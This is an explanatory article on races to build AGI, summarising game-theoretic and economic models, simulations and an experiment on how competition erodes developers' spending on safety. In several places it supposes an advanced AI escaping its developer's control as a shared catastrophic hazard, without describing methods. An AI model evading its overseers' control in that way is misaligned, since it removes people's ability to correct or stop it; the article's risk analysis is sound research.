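# Races to build transformative technologies, and whether developers' beliefs about safety affect them

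## What turns the development of a technology into a race?

In a technology race, two or more states or companies each try to be the first to develop something that none of them yet has. Scientists who feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first saw the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first such bombs, as a race. Today the phrase mostly refers to artificial intelligence. The usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does every kind of mental work at least as well as the most capable people, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Races matter because competitors who want to finish first can accept dangers that they would avoid if they were working alone.

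The races worth worrying about are over transformative technologies, which are powerful enough to change the balance of power or the whole economy. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) compare the possible effects of AGI to those of the Industrial Revolution. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of machines outperforming people at most tasks.

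In an ordinary arms race, the weapon already exists, each side knows roughly what another hundred missiles would do, and a side that falls behind can order more next year. The race can go on indefinitely. A race to develop something new has a finishing line, though the competitors may not know how far off it is or whether they can reach it. They also find it harder to see who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Besides the two old dangers of arms races, being overtaken and stumbling into war, they identify the danger that developers lose control of what they have made.

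### The prize for finishing first

First-mover advantage is what a developer gains by finishing before its rivals rather than after them. At its smallest, this advantage is commercial and may not last. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, took in $13 billion in 2025, nearly three times as much as its rival Anthropic. The business daily Mint reported in *Anthropic's giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI* that Goldman Sachs expected Anthropic to take in $53 billion in 2026, while OpenAI expected $35 billion for itself. Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI by selling coding agents, programs that write software largely on their own.

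The largest lead a developer could gain is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, one big enough to let its holder dominate the world. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the reasoning of those who expect AGI to provide such a lead. They argue that AGI could do most or all labour, and that large numbers of AGI systems working together would then speed up research and economic growth. In their view, the resulting superiority in wealth and technology would turn into military superiority, leaving the runner-up with poor prospects.

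Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the prize is so large. If AI capability came in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15 but not one at level 29, so the winner would need a large lead, and large leads are hard to keep. Rivals can train their own systems on the leader's outputs, steal the leader's model, or sabotage its data centres. Military strength also depends on factories that can produce drones and other weapons in quantity, and software can't quickly replace those. The best reply is that AI may soon do the research that produces better AI, in which case a small lead could grow faster than rivals could copy the leader's advances. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this is possible, but argue that such fast progress would make humans less likely to stay in control of the resulting AI.

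The dispute is about whether a lead in AI grows or shrinks when left alone, which remains unsettled. Even a real lead would not end the race by itself. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) observes that a winner must also stop the others from continuing, or they will get the same technology a little later.

### Why finishing first competes with safety

Developers face a safety-speed trade-off because the time, money and computing power they spend on precautions can't be used to finish sooner. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes safety as a tax on capability, because tests and gradual release lower the risk but slow the work.

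A developer's carelessness matters to its rivals when they face a shared hazard, the chance of a disaster that harms all the racers, whoever causes it. A pathogen that escapes from one country's laboratory can spread to others, and an AI system that escaped its maker's control would not be confined to one country either. A developer who skips safety precautions therefore gets all of the gain in speed, while other people bear much of the risk.

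How much danger a competitor will accept depends on its enmity, which is how much worse it considers a rival's safe win than its own. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) gives an example. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the United States considers a Chinese victory as bad as a loss of control, building is less risky than waiting. Now suppose that the United States could tolerate a safe Chinese success, and that China's chance of losing control is also 10 percent. Waiting then carries only a 2 percent risk (10 percent of 20 percent), compared with 10 percent for building, so the United States should wait.

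### The same contest as two different games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, can combine these factors. In an example using the formula from Roussel and colleagues, two equally capable developers each either pace (hold development to a speed that lets safety work keep up) or race. A safe win scores 100 and a safe loss scores 0. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of finishing first. If only one races, its chance is 80 percent. A racer who wins causes a disaster 15 percent of the time, and a developer who paces never causes one.

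If the disaster costs each side 50 points, a lone racer expects 80 percent of (85 − 7.5), which is 62. Its cautious rival expects 20 points from its remaining chance of a safe win, minus 6 for the disaster the racer may cause, which leaves 14. Each cell of the table gives the developer's score first and the rival's second.

| Disaster costs 50 | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer paces** | 50, 50 | 14, 62 |
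| **Developer races** | 62, 14 | 35, 35 |

The developer does better by racing whether the rival paces (62 against 50) or races (35 against 14). The rival reasons in the same way, so both race and end up with 35, although both would have preferred the 50 they would get if both paced. This situation is called a prisoner's dilemma, after a thought experiment developed at RAND in the 1950s about two captured criminals who must each decide whether to betray the other (RAND, *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025). Mutual racing is the only equilibrium here, meaning the only set of choices in which neither party gains by changing its own choice alone.

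Now make the disaster cost 250 points instead of 50, and leave everything else as it was.

| Disaster costs 250 | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer paces** | 50, 50 | −10, 38 |
| **Developer races** | 38, −10 | 5, 5 |

Against a rival that paces, racing now brings 38 and pacing brings 50, so a developer no longer gains by racing. Against a rival that races, racing is still better, since it brings 5 and pacing brings −10. There are two equilibria, one in which both sides pace and one in which both race. This is an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to pace if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race.

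The change comes when the disaster costs 150 points. That threshold depends on enmity. If a safe loss were worth 30 points instead of 0, a disaster costing 75 would be enough. The threshold also depends on decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead in capability raises the chance of winning. If racing had raised the lone racer's chance to only 57 percent, the racer would have scored under 50 even before counting the cost of a disaster, and nobody would have raced against a cautious rival.

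Believing that a race is dangerous gives a developer a reason to hold back when others hold back only if the danger also applies to racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adjust the rewards across a series of similar tables. When they lower only the reward for mutual racing, to account for catastrophic risks, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. It becomes an assurance game only after they also lower the reward for racing alone, on the grounds that a decisive advantage is doubtful, and raise the reward for mutual restraint.

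Talks alone can't secure an agreement in the first table, because both sides would promise to pace and each would gain by breaking the promise. Something also has to change the scores, such as a certain penalty for cheating that is larger than the 12 points a cheat gains. In the second table the obstacle is doubt about whether the rival will pace. A developer does better by pacing once it thinks the chance of that is above about 56 percent, so anything that raises its confidence past that point can be enough, such as a meeting, a visible slowdown, or verification (checking by inspection, measurement or intelligence that the other side keeps its word). Katzke and Futerman suggest a conditional commitment, in which one side credibly binds itself to hold back provided the other does. This gives the other side reason to join in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma the other side would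 still prefer to race ahead while its partner holds back.

Which table fits AI is still disputed. The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the familiar case for racing, which is that "they" will build AGI if "we" do not, and that this would be worse. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that adding risks such as misuse and loss of control to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. None of this work measures what governments or companies want. Roussel and colleagues derived the 15 percent in the example from surveys of AI researchers about how AI might turn out, and those surveys did not compare a hurried path with a careful one. They call their cautious option a "moratorium", but it is milder than that word suggests, because one side still goes on to win even when both pause. Under a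 lasting ban, neither side would get that prize, so the 50 in the corner would need a different justification.

### Three meanings of "racing"

People who disagree about whether there is an AI race often mean different things by "race". Some mean that companies are moving fast, with frequent releases, enormous spending and long hours. Outsiders can easily see this kind of speed but can learn little about safety from it, because a company with more money and chips can both move faster and test more.

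Others use "racing" to mean skipping precautions, such as when a company releases a model before finishing tests it would have completed if no competitor had been close. A slow developer can do this too. In its strict sense, racing means developing at or near full speed at the expense of precautions the developer would otherwise take. It is hard to prove that a developer would otherwise have taken them, because nobody can observe the same company without rivals.

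A third group has in mind the refusal to stop unless others stop. Developers who hold this position can still do a great deal of safety work. A sensible player in the second table would state this position, and a player in the first table might state it without meaning it. Offering a halt that both sides can check is the way to tell the two players apart.

These meanings explain some contradictions in the literature. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were putting little money into the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between rival laboratories and countries, and many developers published their models for anyone to use. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still thought it far from clear that America and China were racing, partly because Washington had repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips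 to China. But in August 2026 the technology commentator Siegler wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that AI was plainly a race, though one that seemed to have slowed without any formal agreement. Siegler was writing about companies that want the best model, while Rendall and colleagues were writing about states that want lasting dominance. Evidence that states are holding back is only weak evidence that companies are, because companies can cut corners to win a market as readily as to help their country win.

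### Who is competing at the end of 2026

Two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, lead. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, a newsletter of 26 November, scores them level on model quality, with 174 points each. He puts annualised revenue at $81 billion for Anthropic and about $70 billion for OpenAI, and values each at around $1.2 trillion. The revenue figures somewhat overstate Anthropic's lead. Mint notes that Anthropic counts all sales made through cloud partners as its own, while OpenAI leaves out the partners' share.

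Google and Meta are close enough to keep pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counted 12 major models from the four companies between 7 October and 18 November, including four versions of Google's Gemini 4 and three OpenAI models. That brought the year's total to 44, with 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. The Chinese company DeepSeek competes mainly on cost. The Arabic news site Elbadil, in *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026), rates its V4.1-Flash the best value among models that anyone may download and run.

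The form a race takes depends partly on how involved governments are. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024) describe role-playing exercises about the development of advanced AI. In these exercises, races formed between companies alone, between companies with state backing, and directly between states. Races between companies alone arose especially when governments let companies do as they wished and ignored the risks. The present contest looks like that kind of race, with some state backing. In 2024 an advisory commission to the US Congress proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the Trump administration speaks openly of winning. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, but they warn that it may feel compelled to try if Americans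 keep insisting that the race has begun.

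## Why does the wish to be first reduce spending on safety?

Economists first modelled technology races with patents in mind. A patent gives the market to the first inventor, so a firm that finishes slightly later gets little for its work. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models identical firms that each pay for research without knowing when it will succeed. A firm's chance of finishing first is its share of the total research effort (online notes, *Loury (1979)*, 2010). The economist Jennifer Reinganum called such models static, because each firm sets its spending once and never reacts to events. Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole (1983) and Harris and Vickers (1987) studied races in which firms respond to each other's progress, and a firm that falls far enough behind may give up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) points out that in most of this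 work the waste comes from the losers' research spending. A race for a dangerous technology can do further harm, because competitors can also go faster by taking risks that fall on everyone.

### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest model of such a race. Several teams are trying to build the first AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.6 succeeds 60 percent of the time and causes a disaster the other 40 percent.

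Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's enmity toward that rival. At an enmity of 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. For companies, enmity depends partly on how much first place is worth. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) suggests that a firm may prefer a competitor's victory to a disaster if the first-mover advantage is small, or if a disaster would wreck the wider economy the firm relies on.

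In one version of the model, every team can see how capable the others are, and the leader keeps its safety low enough that the runner-up has no reason to overtake. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead in capability and enmity is 0.5, so the runner-up values its own success at 1 and the leader's at 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the runner-up can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under 0.5. It would then succeed almost half the time, for an expected value of nearly 0.5. Staying behind is worth only 0.4, because the leader would succeed 80 percent of the time, so the runner-up overtakes. If the leader lowers its safety to 0.6, the runner-up must cut its own below 0.3 to overtake. Overtaking is then worth slightly less than the 0.3 it expects from staying behind, so it stays behind.

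The same reasoning works for any lead. If the leader's safety is *s*, its lead is Δ and the enmity is *e*, the runner-up gets at most *s* − Δ by overtaking and *s*(1 − *e*) by staying behind. It gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or equivalently *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Halving enmity to 0.5 doubles safety to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40 percent. Once enmity is 0.3 or lower, the leader can choose complete safety without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

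The leader wins in every one of these cases. It still takes risks, because the runner-up would overtake a more careful leader.

Extra teams raise the danger because they tend to shrink the gap between the best team and the second best. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from a range. If the range runs from 0 to 1, their formula gives these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
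|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 42% |
| 3 | 75% | 53% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% |

The risk also falls when teams' capabilities vary more widely. With two teams and enmity 1, quadrupling the range lowers the risk from 67 to 23 percent, because skill then matters much more than skipped precautions. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that it would help to steer research toward kinds of AI in which recklessness adds little speed.

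### When a developer that is behind takes the gamble

In Armstrong's model, each team makes one choice and then the race ends, but real developers can also wait until they understand the technology better. Stafford and colleagues include this option in a preliminary paper about two competing states.

Each state's knowledge rises through three levels, at a pace that depends partly on luck. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. Deploying the powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival as well. A state at the third level has mastered the technology and can deploy it safely, so nobody would be harmed if both states waited until they reached that level.

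Choices about how to use a weapon involve the same trade-off. President Eisenhower let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. This improved their chances of stopping an invasion quickly, but Eisenhower knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start a nuclear war.

In a simplified case, a state that is behind is certain to lose the race if it waits, but deploying now carries an 11 percent chance of disaster. The harm from a disaster is 1, and the harm from losing equals the state's enmity toward its rival. If enmity is 0.5, winning avoids a harm of 0.5 and a disaster adds 0.5, so the state gambles by deploying if its chance of winning is above 11 percent. If enmity is 0.2, winning avoids only 0.2 and a disaster adds 0.8, so the chance of winning must be above 44 percent. A state with a 30 percent chance would therefore gamble against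 the rival it fears more (enmity 0.5) but not against the other (0.2), and a state with a 5 percent chance would gamble against neither.

In the full model, a state that waits may also catch up, which makes waiting more attractive. Whether the laggard deploys early still depends on both enmity and its own capability. It does so if enmity, multiplied by the chance that its inferior technology will settle the race one way or the other, is high enough. Stafford and colleagues prove this for certain ranges of the other inputs, and their numerical checks suggest that it holds more generally.

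A close race can be safer than an unequal one. A capable laggard with high enmity takes fewer risks once it has caught up, because it can then perform as well as before with a version of the technology it understands better. But if its enmity is moderate, or it is too far behind to have much chance, it holds off on taking risks at first, and the danger rises as it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those who are level have little reason to cheat and those far behind give up, but a runner slightly behind may see a shortcut as the only way to win. When a laggard takes risks, the leader may hurry too, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster.

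This differs from Armstrong's model, where a narrower gap always means less safety because the runner-up can compete only by cutting safety. In the later model, a state that is behind can hope to learn enough to win safely.

Competitors can race recklessly even when each one's accidents harm only itself. Stafford and colleagues get similar results when they change their model so that a disaster harms only the state that causes it. They note that more than 15,000 people died in aviation accidents on American soil during the Second World War, when the US military was moving rapidly from biplanes to jets.

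Competitors can also offset an improvement in safety by taking more risk, which economists call risk compensation. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has a disaster risk above about 20 percent each time a state deploys it, both states hold off while one leads, and they deploy only a weaker version if the laggard catches up. If safety research lowers that risk below 17 percent, both states deploy their most powerful version at once. A disaster before the race ends then becomes more likely, even though the technology is safer. When enmity is higher, states already accept greater risks, so a safety improvement is more likely to reduce the total danger.

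### Why firms may race for a prize that is not worth winning

Adding competitors also increases the danger when nobody has a head start. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

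They also find that a firm that achieves AGI can expect to gain on balance only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms take so few precautions that achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but they race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it might as well join and hope to win.

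An example with invented numbers shows how a firm can be better off joining a race that it expects to end badly. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, while a catastrophe is worth −200 to every firm. If the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent, building AGI has an expected value of 60 minus 80, or −20. Now suppose that three other firms are already racing, and that a fourth would barely change the risk. A firm that stays out expects −80. If it joins, it has a one in four chance of being first, which adds a quarter of 60, or 15, so it expects −65. Joining is better, even though all four firms would get zero if none of them raced. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, takes up the same puzzle for the United States and China, which are speeding up their investment despite admitting that AGI could go catastrophically wrong.

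More money or computing power per firm always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on safety depends on how many firms are competing. When there are few, the extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on precautions, but above the critical number of firms, they raise the risk. A government that limits computing power without considering how many firms are competing could therefore make AGI less safe.

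### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

In most of these models, developers hurry because they are competing for the prize and because each bears only part of the damage its speed may cause. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calls the second reason the hazard externality and tries to work out how much each reason contributes.

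The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Each also uses 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower laboratory knows more about controlling AI when it reaches each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any one laboratory destroys the value of all three.

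When the three laboratories race, each spends half its computing power on capability research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If a common rule set that share at the level best for all three together, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent.

To explain the difference, Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the hazard before a laboratory will accept the delay. Gan measures cumulative hazard, the total danger from every month of the takeoff period. Gan also assumes that each month of delay reduces the value of profits by 0.25 percent. Under a common rule, the laboratories therefore accept another month if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percent.

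A laboratory that decides alone bears only a third of the damage its speed may do to the industry, so it demands three times as large a reduction in the hazard, 0.75 percent, in exchange for a month's delay. The prize makes up half of the industry's final value, and a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5. Fear of losing ground therefore adds 7.5 percentage points, so a racing laboratory accepts a month's delay only if it lowers the hazard by about 8.3 percent. In general, the required reduction is *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* the monthly cost of waiting, κ the decisiveness of a head start and π the prize's share of the industry's value.

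Most of the 8.3 percent comes from the contest, but the contest's share of the danger depends on whether Gan removes it before or after the hazard externality. If Gan removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe drops from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the way to the common rule's result. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, the chance drops to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the total improvement. This is because the two forces multiply each other. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the damage also gives three times as much weight to every advantage of speed, including a better chance at the prize.

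The 75 percent figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also runs the model with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed.

| | 75% case | 25% case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Hazard reduction a racing laboratory demands for a month's delay | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Contest's share of the extra risk, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
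| Contest's share, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

In the lower-risk case, the hazard externality explains more of the extra danger than the contest does, on average.

These percentages depend heavily on what Gan assumed. Nobody has measured how much a head start helps an AI company, so Gan picked the value of κ that makes the laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research. The contest therefore accounts for whatever speed the other forces can't explain. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, impatience and the hazard externality are enough to produce a race that fast, and the contest explains none of it. In surveys, AI researchers typically put the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent. Gan replies that those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff and so should be lower than the model's. The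 fit also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months.

The 69-month figure depends on another strong assumption, that computing power doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do. The common rule allows only 0.06 percent of computing power to be used for capability research, but after 69 months of doubling, that share would exceed all the computing power a laboratory had at the start. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 percent.

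Delay also helps only if the laboratories learn about safety in the meantime. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another version of Tan's paper, likewise assumes that the chance of safe AGI starts near zero and approaches certainty as safety research continues. If Gan removes this learning from the model, a slower laboratory just spends longer exposed to danger, and even a common rule would not slow it down. Gan, who used Anthropic's Claude to help with the algebra and code, presents the numbers as an illustrative scenario, so the comparison between the two forces is more useful than the months or the percentages.

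Like Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, Gan finds that more competitors mean more danger. In the 75 percent case, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two laboratories and 81 percent with four.

The two papers reach different conclusions about how rivals respond if one firm holds back. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect them to slow down too, provided the firm's commitment is credible. In Gan's model, a small act of restraint can lead rivals to slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what each laboratory keeps whether or not it wins. Greater restraint slows them in the main example, where the other two laboratories cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent if one adopts the common rule's pace. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 57 percent, which achieves about a quarter of the improvement that a rule for all three would bring.

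Laboratories still have a reason to hurry when they spend more on safety. If all three raise their safety share from 5 to 25 percent, they also raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. Gan therefore expects the race to stay as fast as before under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

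In theory, open publication would slow the race. If all three laboratories published their capability findings immediately, they would always be working from the same knowledge, and the contest would end because none could get ahead. Each laboratory's research would also bring forward everyone's arrival at the technology and raise everyone's danger in the same proportion, so a laboratory weighing its own gains and losses would choose the same pace as the common rule.

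In practice, laboratories publish findings late and keep some secret, which restores the advantage of being ahead. An AI company that releases a finished system but keeps its next one secret, for example, still has a reason to race. Foreign rivals can also read whatever laboratories publish. The model covers only loss of control, so it leaves out the harm that other people could do with published methods.

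### Whether safety can help a firm win

One objection to these models is that safety can be good for business. Customers avoid products that fail, and a careful company may take over the market when a careless rival has to withdraw. Stafford and colleagues accept that the most advantageous design for a state may sometimes be safer in certain respects, but they think trade-offs between safety and advantage are common enough to matter.

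Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model part of this objection in *AI Safety and Competition*. Each of two firms can release an AI product now or test it first and release it later. An early release reveals whether the product is safe, and a firm with an unsafe product pays for the harm and leaves the market. If only one of the two products is safe, its maker can end up with the whole market. But a firm that releases a safe product early keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives later.

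To see how these forces compare, suppose a safe product earns 100 in each of two periods for a firm that has the market to itself, while an unsafe one costs it 500 in liability. Firms that are in the market together split both the earnings and the liability. There is a 20 percent chance that the products are unsafe, they share the same flaws, and testing finds every flaw. The formulas in Choi and colleagues then give each firm these expected profits:

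| Market share the early firm keeps | Both wait | Both release early | Only one releases early: early firm | Only one releases early: late firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 30 | 44 | 16 |
| 70% | 40 | 30 | 36 | 24 |
| 60% | 40 | 30 | 28 | 32 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, so both firms release early and end up with 30 instead of 40. The second row is an assurance game, where Choi and colleagues call early release a race driven by fear of missing out. In the third row, waiting is always better. The products and their dangers are the same in all three rows, so whether the firms race depends on how much of the market the early firm keeps.

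The objection is stronger when the two products have separate flaws. In the first row, if each product had an independent 20 percent chance of being unsafe, each firm would expect 48 if both waited. A firm that released early alone would expect only about 47, so neither would gain by moving first. Part of the reason is that each firm now has a 16 percent chance of having the only safe product. That outcome is less likely for AI companies that build on similar methods, because they are more likely to share flaws.

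Shared flaws can also lead firms to wait for each other instead of racing. If testing is unreliable, a firm can learn more about its own product by watching what happens to its rival's, so it has a reason to let the rival release first. Both firms may then hold back even when they would earn more in total by releasing early. Choi and colleagues find that firms rush their releases when the chance of an unsafe product is low, wait for each other when it is higher, and, when it is higher still, would not want to release early even if they were cooperating.

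The market rewards caution in this model because people find out which products are unsafe, the firm responsible pays at least some of the cost, and a careful firm survives to take that firm's customers. These conditions could hold when an AI system writes faulty software or leaks private data. But customers may not notice a weakness that matters only once AI is much more capable, and a catastrophe that destroyed the whole industry would leave no market for the careful firm to win.

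## Do people cut safety when they fall behind?

Stafford and colleagues predict that a developer slightly behind its rival may take a reckless shortcut. They assume that developers judge every probability correctly. Other researchers have modelled developers who copy whatever has worked for others, and then had people play the same kind of race for money.

### How unsafe play spreads by imitation

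*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds between two developers. In each round, each developer makes a safe or an unsafe move. A safe move costs money and takes the developer one step forward, while an unsafe move costs nothing and takes it *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. The developers share a small income from each round in proportion to their speed, and whoever finishes first wins a much larger prize. A developer that makes only unsafe moves has a probability *p* of a setback that destroys everything it has earned. If half its moves are unsafe, the probability is half of *p*.

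Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers. Some always move safely, some always move unsafely, and others start safely and then copy their rival's last move. Occasionally, a developer compares its earnings with another's and tends to adopt the other's strategy if the other has earned more, so strategies that earn more spread.

When the prize is near, it matters far more than the income from each round. Two safe developers finish together and get half the prize each. Two unsafe developers also get half each, *s* times as fast, but keep it with a probability of 1 − *p*. Two safe developers therefore do better than two unsafe ones if (1 − *p*)*s* is below 1, which means *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. If unsafe moves are 1.5 times as fast, that threshold is 33 percent.

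Safe play spreads only when the risk of a setback is much higher. A developer that plays safe gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If it plays unsafe and avoids a setback, it gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, *s* times as fast. When it is equally likely to meet either kind of rival, playing safe is better only if ½ is more than 1½ × *s*(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78 percent in the example.

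When the risk of disaster from unsafe development is between 33 and 78 percent, developers in the model end up cutting safety, even though they would all earn more if everyone played safe. Below 33 percent, developers earn most when all of them cut safety, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation would then do harm. But their calculations leave out customers and bystanders, who might disagree.

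With five developers instead of two, the upper threshold rises from 78 to 94 percent, because a larger group is more likely to include a reckless developer, who then wins. But when the prize is distant, safe play spreads at much lower levels of risk, because developers have less reason to hurry and a steady income to protect.

Han and colleagues also tested a version of the model in which a setback destroys the careful rival's earnings, and the thresholds for a near prize stayed the same. In this model, a careful developer that has lost the race has almost nothing left to lose, so the result does not extend to disasters worse than defeat.

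In these simulations, any developer can compete with and copy any other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) instead gave each developer a limited set of contacts. Placing developers on a grid with four neighbours each made almost no difference, but unsafe play became much less common when a few developers had many more contacts than the rest. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could therefore influence everyone by focusing on a well-connected minority. However, only a handful of companies are at the front of AI, so it is doubtful that they learn by copying others in a large population, as the simulated developers do.

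### An experiment with paid players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned the model into a two-player game. They recruited 471 participants through the online platform Prolific, of whom 340 finished and 338 were included in the main analysis. Participants earned £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5.

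Each participant ran an imaginary company in a race against one other player. A safe move advanced the company one step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. The two players chose at the same time, then saw each other's moves and progress. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, so it lasted nine rounds on average, and nobody knew which round would be the last.

Players also earned a little in each round, in units worth 2p:

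| | Rival moves safely | Rival moves unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **Player moves safely** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player moves unsafely** | 2.4 | 2 |

These figures come from dividing 4 units in proportion to speed and charging 1 unit for a safe move. Two safe players each got 2 and paid 1, leaving 1. If only one player moved unsafely, that player made 1.5 of the pair's 2.5 steps and took 60 percent of the 4 units, or 2.4. The safe player got the other 1.6 and paid 1, leaving 0.6. Two unsafe players each kept 2. An unsafe move therefore earned more within the round, whatever the other player did.

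The player with more steps at the end won 100 units, and players who tied got 50 each. Only someone who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The maximum risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A player's own risk was that maximum multiplied by the share of their moves that were unsafe. In the 60 percent group, someone who moved unsafely half the time had a 30 percent risk.

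These rules give players a strong incentive to make a single unsafe move. In a nine-round race in the 60 percent group, for example, the best plan against a rival who always moves safely is to make one unsafe move and then play safely. A player who moves safely throughout ties and gets 59 units. With one unsafe move, the player wins by half a step and gets 110.4 units, with a 6.7 percent chance of losing them, so the expected value is 103. Nine unsafe moves bring 121.6 units but a 60 percent chance of losing them, so the expected value is only 49.

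### What the players responded to

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before the experiment, and the data supported neither. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but in both groups about 56 percent of moves after the first round were unsafe. They also expected people who like gambling to take more risks in the race. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. Each step towards the riskier gambles was associated with about 2 percent lower odds of an unsafe move, a difference indistinguishable from no effect.

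In the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, 64 percent of moves were unsafe. This suggests that people respond to danger, though not very precisely. But the groups played in different months and differed in makeup. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group. After adjusting for nationality, age, sex and taste for gambling, chance could explain the difference in unsafe moves.

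The rival's last move predicted players' moves better. The odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after the rival moved unsafely as after the rival moved safely, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. Some of this may be retaliation or self-defence, but some pairs may also have been more reckless than others from the start. In a second analysis that allows for such differences, the odds ratio falls to 1.3 for players who had just moved safely and 1.8 for those who had just moved unsafely.

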